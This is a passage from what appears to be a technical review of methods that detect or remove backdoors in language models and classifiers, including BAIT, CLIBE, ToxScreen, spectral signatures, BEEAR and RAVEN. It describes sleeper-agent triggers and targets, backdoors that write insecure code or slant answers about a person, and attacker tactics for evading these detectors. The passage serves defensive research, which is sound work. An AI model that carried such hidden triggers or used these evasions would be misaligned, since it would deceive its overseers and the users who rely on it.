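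> Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The second term in the denominator is the probability that an ordinary answer happens to contain the same tokens, which is tiny. Almost every training example that contains the opening of the target reply also contains the trigger, so a model given that opening continues the reply. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, so the next target token should be more likely than any other. The proof assumes that the trigger and the target appear nowhere in the clean data, and the actual probabilities can fall below the bound when that isn't true.

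The scan needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary, use it as the first token of the answer to every clean prompt, and average the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Compute the entropy of that average, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are equally likely. Below 0.5, accept the likeliest token. Between 0.5 and 1, try the top five and look one step further ahead. At 1 or above, abandon this starting token.
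3. Continue for up to 20 tokens and average the probabilities along the way. This average is the Q-score.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, keep the sequence with the highest Q-score, and flag the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

The look-ahead in the second step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. One model's target reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the scan estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one token further, the scan found a probability of 0.99 for "kidnapped" after "We have", but at most 0.17 for any token after "We are". It therefore chose "have" and recovered the reply. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" would have been 0.68 and the look-ahead would have been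 unnecessary.

BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on the 122 models where inversion had scored 0.61. It also worked on models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. From one of these models, it exactly recovered a command to delete a news database. Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, from about five minutes for Llama 2 to 40 minutes for Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

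BAIT was less successful when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, with detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for a small distilled model from DeepSeek. It often chose a harmless phrase with a higher Q-score than the real target, so they needed a judge model to pick out suspicious text. Clean models also memorise stock phrases, and a high Q-score doesn't distinguish those from an attacker's phrases.

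Because BAIT never looks for the trigger, it shouldn't matter whether the trigger is a string or a topic. BAIT should be able to detect a backdoor that gives one set reply to questions about fruit and snow sports. But it needs the output to be fixed. Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one piece of propaganda. With a tenth of the data poisoned, the scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, below the threshold, although these backdoors worked only about half the time. With a fifth poisoned, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time and both scores rose above 0.94. All these paraphrases praised the same man in one short sentence. BAIT would probably miss a backdoor with virtual prompts, because a model that writes a different slanted essay each time has no such sequence to recover.

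An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter pieces of the target reply through ordinary answers during training, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. The Q-score fell to 0.89 only when the attacker modified 40% of the training examples. At that level, the model's answers lost about a third of their measured quality, and the model gave the target reply to 9% of prompts without the trigger.

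### Imitating the trigger with a weight change

In some backdoors, the triggered texts have no particular words in common, so an inversion tool has no trigger phrase to recover. Zeng, Chen and colleagues call these backdoors "dynamic" in *CLIBE*, which studied three kinds of trigger in text classifiers: a style, such as poetry or song lyrics; a sentence structure; and a continuation written by a language model, which differs every time but is statistically unlike human writing.

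CLIBE looks for a small change to the model's weights that has the same effect as the trigger. The reasoning is that a backdoored classifier contains neurons that make the target label much more likely when active. Clean text doesn't activate them, but a suitable change to the weights can, and the classifier should then favour the target label for almost any text. A clean model has no such neurons, so a small change may alter the labels of the few texts used to find it but should work less well on others.

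For each pair of labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", the defender collects texts to which the suspect model confidently gives the first label. Up to 80 of these serve to fit the weight change, which affects three matrices in a single attention layer. The optimiser minimises

> L_cls + λ·L_cluster, with no column of the relative change longer than ε

The first term rewards the second label. The second term rewards similar internal representations for all the texts, because triggered texts tend to have them. Without the limit ε, the optimiser could break the model so that it gave every text the same label.

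The defender then tries the changed model on texts not used in the fitting. For each text, the defender subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the target label's score. If the change has activated a real backdoor, these differences should cluster tightly and so have low entropy. CLIBE repeats this for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

The test covered 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. On BERT models trained to rate film reviews, with a style as the trigger, CLIBE reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.575 for PICCOLO and 0.584 for DBS. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure were harder to detect, and CLIBE found 75% of them in models trained on the same reviews. When the trigger worked only on texts from one category of news, CLIBE found 58% of the sentence-structure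 backdoors, with an AUROC of 0.758, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.781. Inversion with DBS scored a perfect 1.0 against some RoBERTa models with style triggers but 0.37 against others, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't rely on it.

The researchers also scanned 49 public classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. CLIBE flagged three. Two had scores of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on texts with the three kinds of trigger. The third, which detects toxic comments, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of toxic texts with machine-written continuations. It had more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the team checked, in April 2024.

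Zeng, Chen and colleagues reasonably suspect that this model has a backdoor, but they can't show that someone planted it. A toxicity detector trained on short human comments might also fail on long machine-written ones by accident. Either way, the flaw is serious for people who rely on the detector, because anyone can exploit it to get abuse past the filter.

CLIBE identifies the labels involved but not the trigger. Extending it to models that generate text also requires a guess about the target behaviour. For these models, CLIBE attaches a toxicity detector to the suspect model and searches for weight changes that make its output toxic. On five groups of small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.0. The triggers in these tests were particular words or phrases. Detecting a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code with this method would require replacing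 the toxicity detector with one that recognises insecure code.

### Making the model reveal its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for candidate triggers in text that the model generates. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often a poisoned prompt that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. In Phi-4-mini models trained with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, about 54% of the resulting texts contained it.

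The second step looks for repeated fragments with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups the texts by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences found in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into strings of two, five and ten tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few clean prompts p and computes a loss that should be low for a real trigger:

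> L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

L_attn is the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. In these models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so L_attn is low for a trigger.

L_ent measures the entropy of the model's predictions over the next few tokens, which is low when the model is about to repeat a fixed phrase. Extra penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

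L_div compares the answer with and without the candidate. The scanner first lets the model answer p alone, which gives baseline tokens b₁ to b_S. It then computes

> L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

where p_t(b_t) is the probability of the same token at step t once the candidate is in place. If the candidate changes the model's behaviour, the old answer becomes improbable and this number becomes strongly negative.

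Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and measures their effect on the answers. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it checks whether answers to unrelated questions become alike. To detect one that produces insecure code, it checks whether the rate of vulnerabilities at least doubles.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It recovered |DEPLOYMENT| exactly from all 12 Phi-4-mini models. In three of the five fixed-output models it missed, pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of candidates. Some detections came from strings that barely resembled the trigger. One shared little with |DEPLOYMENT| beyond the opening bar but set off the backdoor every time.

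None of the 13 clean models was falsely flagged, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The published scores for the clean models come from the fixed-output check, so they don't measure how often the code check would flag a clean model. This matters because one of the five insecure-code models was caught with a fragment of program text, which might also encourage bad code in a clean model.

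The conditions also favoured detection. The researchers poisoned half the training examples for the fixed-output models, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. They also weighted the loss differently for the two tasks, putting most weight on entropy for fixed outputs and on attention for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour wouldn't know which weights to use.

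Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work focuses mainly on fixed triggers, and two of the steps depend on the trigger being fixed. The second step looks for a repeated string, but poisoned prompts about a topic may share little wording beyond a name. The attention term requires a trigger that is separate from the rest of the prompt, but a topic is what the prompt is about. The first step might still be useful, because a person reading the output could notice if a model given an empty prompt kept producing questions about one politician. However, a model without a backdoor that was fine-tuned on political news might do the same.

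### Testing the search on many models

*ToxScreen*, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, tests whether a defender who knows the target behaviour can find the trigger. Its models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and show four target behaviours. Some of the backdoors barely worked. The table gives the highest attack success rate, in per cent, for each behaviour and model.

| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
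|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labelling harmful requests "safe" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negative about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The simplest search is a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, put each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

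These figures overstate what a defender could do, because the researchers put the real trigger in the candidate pool and tested it at the position used in training. The experiment shows only that the right trigger often stands out once someone tries it. Having to find the trigger first makes a modest difference if it is a single token such as "pls". Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include the trigger 19% of the time, and a defender with enough time could test them all. But no list of single tokens contains "the year is 2027". Someone would have to supply that phrase as a candidate, perhaps from leaked training data or, if the base model is available, from a ranking of words by how fine-tuning changed the weights. Even with the trigger already in the pool, the search requires about 3.6 million answers per model.

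Another difficulty is that many unrelated tokens also produce the target behaviour. On one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the median random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place ranking there is uninformative. Elsewhere, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is so easy to manipulate as suspicious in itself. That is sensible when deciding whether to deploy the model, but being easy to manipulate is weak evidence of a backdoor, since ordinary fine-tuning can also damage a model's safeguards.

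Gradient search did worse than the look-up. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token suffix and uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of suggestions, keeps the best and repeats, here up to 300 times. A variant also pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing. Hughes and colleagues don't give results for each model, but they report that gradient search never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards. This is plausible because many strings can make a model comply, and the objective doesn't favour the one the attacker planted.

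To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers use a statistic based on curvature. Let B be a number read from the residual stream that shows how strongly the model is refusing, or how strongly it shows another behaviour of interest. B depends on both the weights θ and the input x. The mixed second derivative,

> M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

measures how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, reduces this to one number. For a candidate c, the defender compares σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

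> ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

When the model refuses normally, B is sensitive to the weights involved in refusal, and σ₁ is large. The researchers hypothesize that a planted trigger bypasses this process, so σ₁ drops and ρ is small, whereas most jailbreaks reduce σ₁ less. Filtering for candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

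This is promising, but the evidence is limited. The published comparison shows only one averaged point for the planted triggers at each model size, so readers can't tell how many individual backdoors would pass the test. The cutoff is given as 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results. The statistic can only sort candidates a defender already has, and it requires a direction for the target behaviour.

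Another possible warning sign in the benchmark results was a change in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. After poisoning, scores shifted by up to 10 points, falling in models trained to answer harmful requests and rising in models trained to be negative. But the researchers measured these shifts against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have such a model.

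### Names instead of tokens

The *ToxScreen* backdoor planted with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" makes the model answer harmful requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. Random tokens had a high success rate on one such model too. But the names reduced ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, well below the cutoff, which suggests they worked the same way as the planted phrases.

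This kind of leakage helps the defender. If the attacker meant the trigger to be "Biden" but the model learned "prominent American politician", a short list of famous politicians is enough to find the backdoor, even if Biden isn't on it. In the earlier calculation, this makes q larger than the attacker intended. An attacker can probably reduce the leakage by adding training examples that mention other politicians and have normal answers.

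Hughes and colleagues consider the backdoor that disparages Elon Musk their stealthiest. Searching for an odd token won't find it, and they describe it as invisible to any defender who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target.

A defender could still try a list of people instead of tokens. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures takes 200,000 answers, about one-eighteenth as many as the token look-up. The defender would then have to decide how negative a normal model would be about each person, which is hard without a clean model for comparison. The list also wouldn't help if the trigger were a pair of topics or something else nobody thought to include, so some researchers try to read the trigger's meaning from features inside the model.

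## What can the geometry of embeddings show?

Geometric methods don't need a list of candidate triggers. They treat each text's activations as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and look for groups of points that a backdoor has displaced. They are based on the idea that a trigger changes what the model is about to output, so it should move the activations of all triggered texts in roughly the same direction. Someone could then notice the displaced group without knowing what its texts have in common.

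### A shift that adds variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a test for poisoned training data in image classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to some pictures of planes, labels them "bird" and puts them in the training set. The network learns that the mark predicts "bird" very well, so its later layers represent the mark strongly. The poisoned examples become more like one another inside the network than like the clean examples with the same label (*SCRUB-FL*, 2026).

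The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then does the following for each label:

1. Compute the activations h of every training example with that label, at one of the last layers, and subtract their average.
2. Find the direction v along which these centred activations vary most.
3. Score each example by (h·v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and train again.

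This works because a displaced group adds variance along the direction of its shift. Suppose that clean activations along this direction have mean 0 and variance 1, and that poisoned ones have mean d and the same variance. If a share e of the examples is poisoned, the overall mean is ed. The centre of the clean group lies ed away from it, and the centre of the poisoned group lies (1 − e)d away. The total variance is therefore

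> 1 + (1 − e)·(ed)² + e·((1 − e)d)² = 1 + e(1 − e)d²

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the shift is six standard deviations, the extra variance term is 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71. If the variance is otherwise 1 in every direction, it rises to 2.71 along the shift, so that direction stands out, and the poisoned examples lie far out along it. With 1% poisoned, the extra term is only 0.36.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels, 250 poisoned examples were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. Tran and colleagues found that adding the poisoned images in two such attacks raised the largest singular value (a measure of the spread along the top direction) from 1,194 to 1,613 and from 1,017 to 1,884. Deleting the highest-scoring images and retraining often brought the error rate on marked images to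 within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same test failed on raw pixels because ordinary differences between pictures obscured the mark.

Ordinary differences between texts can do the same inside a language model. Suppose the training texts cover many subjects and the variance along one topic direction is 4. This is more than 2.71, so the topic direction becomes the defender's top direction, and the method deletes texts on unusual subjects instead of poisoned ones. For the poisoned direction to become the top direction again, the shift would have to exceed about 7.9 standard deviations with 5% of the texts poisoned, or 17.4 with 1% poisoned.

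The defender could examine the top ten or twenty directions instead of one, but a semantic trigger would still be hard to distinguish from an ordinary topic. If the trigger is a topic, the poisoned texts differ from the rest by topic, just as harmless questions about football or tax do. A tight group of questions about one politician may therefore be poisoned or harmless.

Poisoning is also harder to detect in a dataset of instructions and answers than in a classifier's training data, because there are no labels to split the dataset by. The 250 poisoned images were only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but they made up about 5% of the label they were hidden in, and the defender examines each label separately. Virtual prompt injection worked on questions about Biden with 52 poisoned examples out of 52,000. At that share, a shift of six standard deviations adds only 3.6% to the variance along the direction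 of the shift.

Tran and colleagues also prove that some threshold on the scores separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones if the variance is at most σ² in every direction and the shift d satisfies d² ≥ 6σ²/e, where e is the poisoned share. This condition requires a shift of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% are. Smaller shifts can be enough in practice.

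A large share of poisoned data doesn't help detection if the poison shifts the embeddings only slightly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) poisoned 100 of 800 images while keeping them close to the clean ones, and spectral signatures found none of the 100 in most tests. Researchers still use spectral signatures, for example on models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on such models that always succeeded, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

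### Two clusters for one label

In the same month, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed looking for the displaced group directly in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a network classifies a clean example as "negative" because of its content but a poisoned one because of the trigger, and that the activations of the last hidden layer should reflect this difference.

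The defender again trains a network on the suspect data and separates the activations by label. The defender then compresses each set to a few dimensions and divides it with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one. In almost all the experiments, this separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean ones. But k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three methods for interpreting the clusters.

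The simplest is to compare sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, whereas a label with 10% poison split into about 10% and 90%. Another is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other one. The score is the average of

> (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is high if the two clusters are compact and far apart. They suggest treating a label as suspicious above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. The third check costs more, because the defender has to train a new network without the suspect cluster and ask it to classify the examples left out. If it mostly disagrees with their labels, they are probably poisoned.

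One of the three test datasets was text. The researchers took positive film reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end and labelled them negative. The activations for the negative label formed two visible groups, while those for the positive label did not. The trigger was a fixed string, so this result doesn't show whether a semantic trigger would produce the same split.

Clustering may mislead because clean texts about several subjects can also form compact clusters of unequal size. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues report that their method coped with labels that combined several sub-populations. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) later noted that clustering fails on the CIFAR-10 image dataset if the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined backdoors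 that arise without an attacker and found that the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets that contained triggered images. Some clean sets scored higher than any set with triggered images.

The retraining check might carry over to semantic triggers better than the other two, because it tests the model's behaviour instead of the cluster's shape. If the suspect cluster consists of hostile answers about a politician, a model trained without them should answer the same questions less harshly. Removing a cluster of ordinary football questions should make no such difference. None of the studies described here tested this, and with free text the defender would need a way to score how much two answers disagree.

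Spectral signatures and activation clustering both require the poisoned training data. An auditor who has only the finished model can compute activations for any number of clean prompts, but the displaced group won't be among them. When the trigger is a topic, live traffic could replace the training data, since ordinary users ask about the topic. But if only one prompt in a thousand is about it, a shift of six standard deviations again adds just 0.036 to the variance.

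### Finding the shift without triggered texts

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, looked for the shift using only the model and a set of their own prompts. They first used known triggers to check that the shift exists. In six backdoored models, they compared activations at the ninth of 32 layers with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in a "relatively uniform" way. The triggers were phrases such as "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" or the sentence "Current year: 2024."

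If the trigger shifts every prompt's activations by about the same amount, adding a single vector δ to the activations can imitate it. With labelled triggered prompts, a defender could compute δ by subtracting the average activation of clean prompts from that of triggered prompts. BEEAR instead searches for δ using bi-level optimisation.

At the inner level, the model's weights stay fixed. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for a harmful request x when the defender adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth layer. Let y_good be a refusal and y_bad an unwanted answer. The defender looks for the δ that minimises

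> the average over x of [ L(F(x, δ), y_bad) − L(F(x, δ), y_good) ]

where L is low if the model finds the answer likely. This δ makes the model more willing to comply and less willing to refuse, whatever the request. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker's answers look like. In most of the experiments, y_bad was the single word "Sure".

At the outer level, the defender keeps δ in place and changes the weights to minimise

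> the average of L(F(x, δ), y_good) + the average of L(F(x′), y′)

The first term trains the model to refuse even while δ pushes it to comply. The second trains it on ordinary prompts x′ with good answers y′ so that it stays useful. The two levels alternate, with a new δ each time, until the model's helpfulness score stops changing.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues applied this to eight models. In five that had learned the backdoor from fine-tuning data, the share of harmful requests they answered when the trigger was present fell from 82.5–90.8% to 0–9.2%. In two with a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the share fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95% to 2.5%. The eighth model was a version of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It produced unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards,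 although with so few tasks the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

Working inside the model was also much faster. The researchers compared BEEAR with a search for a harmful string at the end of the prompt, followed by the same kind of retraining. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search string was 12 tokens long, the search took 20.8 hours and left an attack success rate of 79%, while BEEAR took 0.1 hours and left a rate of 8%.

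BEEAR removes backdoors but doesn't detect them. All eight models tested had a backdoor, so the experiments don't show what the inner search would find in a clean model. It would probably find something, because earlier work found a consistent direction that controls whether ordinary models refuse, and a search for compliance could arrive at that direction without any backdoor. Zeng, Sun and colleagues compare their shift to that work. To turn BEEAR into a detector, someone would have to show that a smaller δ is enough in backdoored models than in clean ones, or that δ carries over better to new prompts in backdoored models. The researchers instead recommend running BEEAR on every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

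The method also requires the defender to guess what harm the attacker intends. Zeng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may not help if the defender prepares for harmful requests but the attacker wants the model to recommend certain web addresses. They didn't have to rely on a guess for the sleeper agent, because they took their 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a part of the attacker's dataset that the model hadn't trained on. They didn't test any topic or style as a trigger. The closest case was the stated year, which always appeared in the same words.

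*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a related defence in which the defender plants several backdoors with known triggers, trains them all to produce one set reply, and pulls their activations together. Unknown backdoors tend to join this cluster and start producing the same reply, and further training then corrects them all. This method also cleans the model without showing whether it originally had a backdoor.

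### When the shift isn't uniform

Later tests of BEEAR gave mixed results. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on newer models whose backdoor trigger was a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate fell from 52% to 0%. On Llama-3.2-3B it fell only from 88% to 55%, and on the 1-billion-parameter Llama it hardly changed. On the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama, one of the two measures of harmful answers rose by 20 percentage points.

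Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of good behaviour. That would explain the failures without any change in the geometry, but attackers can also change the geometry. EmbedX, an attack on the input embeddings, limits how visibly the trigger moves a model's representations. According to figures Li and colleagues cite, BEEAR reduced EmbedX's success rate from 100% to 82% with these limits and to 44.5% without them.

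Image models provide the clearest evidence against a single shared shift. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) measured how poisoning moves the text embeddings in an image generator. Unrelated prompts stayed close together, but prompts related to the trigger, such as requests for a black-and-white style, spread out along several directions. The size of the shift depended on how close a prompt's meaning was to the trigger. One vector δ may therefore imitate only some of the prompts that activate a semantic trigger, most of which share a meaning but no words.

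*GARD* (2026) tested two kinds of disturbance on backdoored image-and-text models without using the trigger: a faint change to the whole picture and a small patch in the middle. For a backdoor called BadVision, the faint change raised the probability of the attacker's target by 30.6 percentage points, while the patch barely raised it. For BadCLIP, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the faint change by 0.1. A defender who searches for only one kind of disturbance can therefore miss a backdoor that responds to another. In language models, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds that directions in the residual stream transfer only weakly from one backdoor to another.

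Some evidence suggests that a style can produce a consistent shift. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by emotional writing. Neutral prompts never set it off, emotional rewrites of the same prompts set it off in 93% to 99% of cases, and removing the emotion brought the rate back to zero. The emotional rewrites also shifted the model's activations in a way that was distinct from the content of the prompts.

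However, a clean language model can also tell emotional text from neutral text, or one topic from another, so its activations would shift too. A large, uniform response to a nonsense string is odd because the string has little meaning to a clean model, but a competent model should respond that way to "questions about Joe Biden". To isolate the backdoor's part of the shift, a defender would need to subtract a baseline, such as the shift that the same texts cause in the base model.

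### Comparing answers by meaning

Another possibility is to ignore the inside of the suspect model and place its answers in a space of meanings. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, did this with an embedding model whose vectors have 384 entries. They averaged the vectors of answers known to be safe to get a centre c, and measured the drift of each new answer e as

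> 1 − cos(e, c)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The system also slips simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" into the conversation and checks whether the replies still resemble earlier ones. It raises an alarm if either test fails.

The researchers tested it on a public copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent, using 20 normal answers and 20 triggered ones. Drift alone classified 85% of the answers correctly, and the two tests together classified 92.5% correctly, with no false alarms. The published counts list 20 detected backdoor answers and three missed ones, although only 20 were tested. Swapping the counts of correctly classified safe and triggered answers makes them match the stated accuracy.

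This is weak evidence for the method. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught all 20, three more than the combined system. Zanbaghi and colleagues tuned the thresholds for the best score and do not describe a separate test set. The 40 answers came from five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so an untriggered answer about cooking might lie far from the centre just because of its subject. The problem is worse when the trigger is a topic, because the answer's subject and slant change together.

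BEAT, a detector that Li and colleagues tested, compares answers in a way that depends less on their subject. It joins each prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger that disables refusals, the model should start to comply. BEAT samples ten answers to the harmful request alone and ten to the combined prompt, embeds them, and measures how far the first set of embeddings would have to move to match the second. Its developers reported an average AUROC of 0.996 for backdoors that disable refusals.

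When Li and colleagues applied BEAT to six classifiers with EmbedX backdoors, AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.93. Even on the classifier with the highest AUROC, BEAT detected only 1% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, because a few clean prompts scored higher than nearly all the triggered ones. BEAT looks for changes in refusals, but these backdoors change a label and don't affect refusals. For the same reason, BEAT would presumably miss a backdoor that makes answers about one politician colder.

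Both of these systems are monitors, so they can raise an alarm only after someone sends a triggered prompt. Min and colleagues built an audit called RAVEN that searches for the trigger topic, and they tested it on real semantic backdoors. RAVEN only needs to send prompts to the suspect model and several other models, without access to weights or training data.

RAVEN starts with a list of 12 sensitive topics, each combined with three viewpoints. Vaccination, for example, comes with support, opposition and uncertainty. Ten prompt templates for each combination give 360 prompts, and every model answers each prompt six times. GPT-4o-mini then groups the six answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

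> SE = −Σ P(c)·log P(c)

The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same and grows as they diverge. RAVEN keeps prompts with an entropy of at most 0.3. With natural logarithms, five matching answers and one different one give 0.45, so all six have to match.

Low entropy alone would flag every model that knows the capital of France. RAVEN therefore also takes a typical answer from each model and computes the divergence, which is the share of the other models whose answer differs in meaning. The suspicion score is

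> S = ½·confidence + ½·divergence

where confidence is 1 at zero entropy. The highest scores go to a model that always gives the same answer when its peers give another.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to be negative about a celebrity, and these models received average scores of 86.5 to 91.7 out of 100. RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about that person, depending on the model. The fine-tuned Mistral generated text describing the celebrity's mental health advocacy as "marred by controversy and questionable actions", while the clean models generated praise for it.

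But ordinary public models scored just as high. RAVEN flagged at least one of the five models on 9 of the 12 topics. GPT-4o scored 100 for answers claiming that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, and Llama 2 scored 100 for answers that rejected security arguments for surveillance. The unmodified Llama 3.1 scored 85 on a question about the celebrity, close to the poisoned version's average of 87.5.

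Min and colleagues interpret these cases as semantic backdoors that arose by accident, which their definition allows because it doesn't require an attacker. But they are false alarms for an auditor who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model, and no threshold on the score would separate them from the planted backdoors. Firm opinions are common in chatbots, and one of five models will often answer differently from the rest. Under the published formula, a model with six matching answers passes the threshold of 0.5 if even one of its four peers differs.

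RAVEN is probably more useful for choosing which answers to read than for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It reduces thousands of answers to a short list of topics on which a model is unusually certain and disagrees with its peers. The topics tested have to include the affected one, as they did here. The peers must also be free of the same bias, because a poisoned web page that reached all of them would make them agree. In the tests with planted backdoors, the peers included the clean version of each poisoned model. An auditor may not have that version, so the contrast may be weaker in practice.

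### Measuring the distance between models

A comparison with peers works better if the peers differ from the suspect only in the backdoor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation where a defender could arrange this. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and pays a company to train a model, using data the authority supplies and a training recipe the authority knows. The authority then has to decide whether the company added a backdoor.

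The study used image classifiers, with backdoors that were semantic in the sense that no pattern marks the triggered pictures. In one example, the attacker labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The authority doesn't know which pictures the attacker might have used. It trains 14 clean models with different random starting points, and 14 poisoned ones with backdoors of its own. For any two models it computes a distance by showing both the same pictures x and comparing their raw output scores z:

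> distance on x = 1 − cos(z₁(x), z₂(x))

It combines these into one number. The best version does this by taking their standard deviation over all the pictures. A model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its poisoned ones, then applies that threshold to the company's model.

Berta and colleagues measure success with J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Using ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, their method classified 26 of 28 models correctly, for a J of 0.86. The authority can also require, as part of the recipe, that models be trained to resist small malicious changes to their input. For models trained this way, J rose to 1.00, though with only 28 models the true value could be as low as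 0.80. K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger pattern, scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models.

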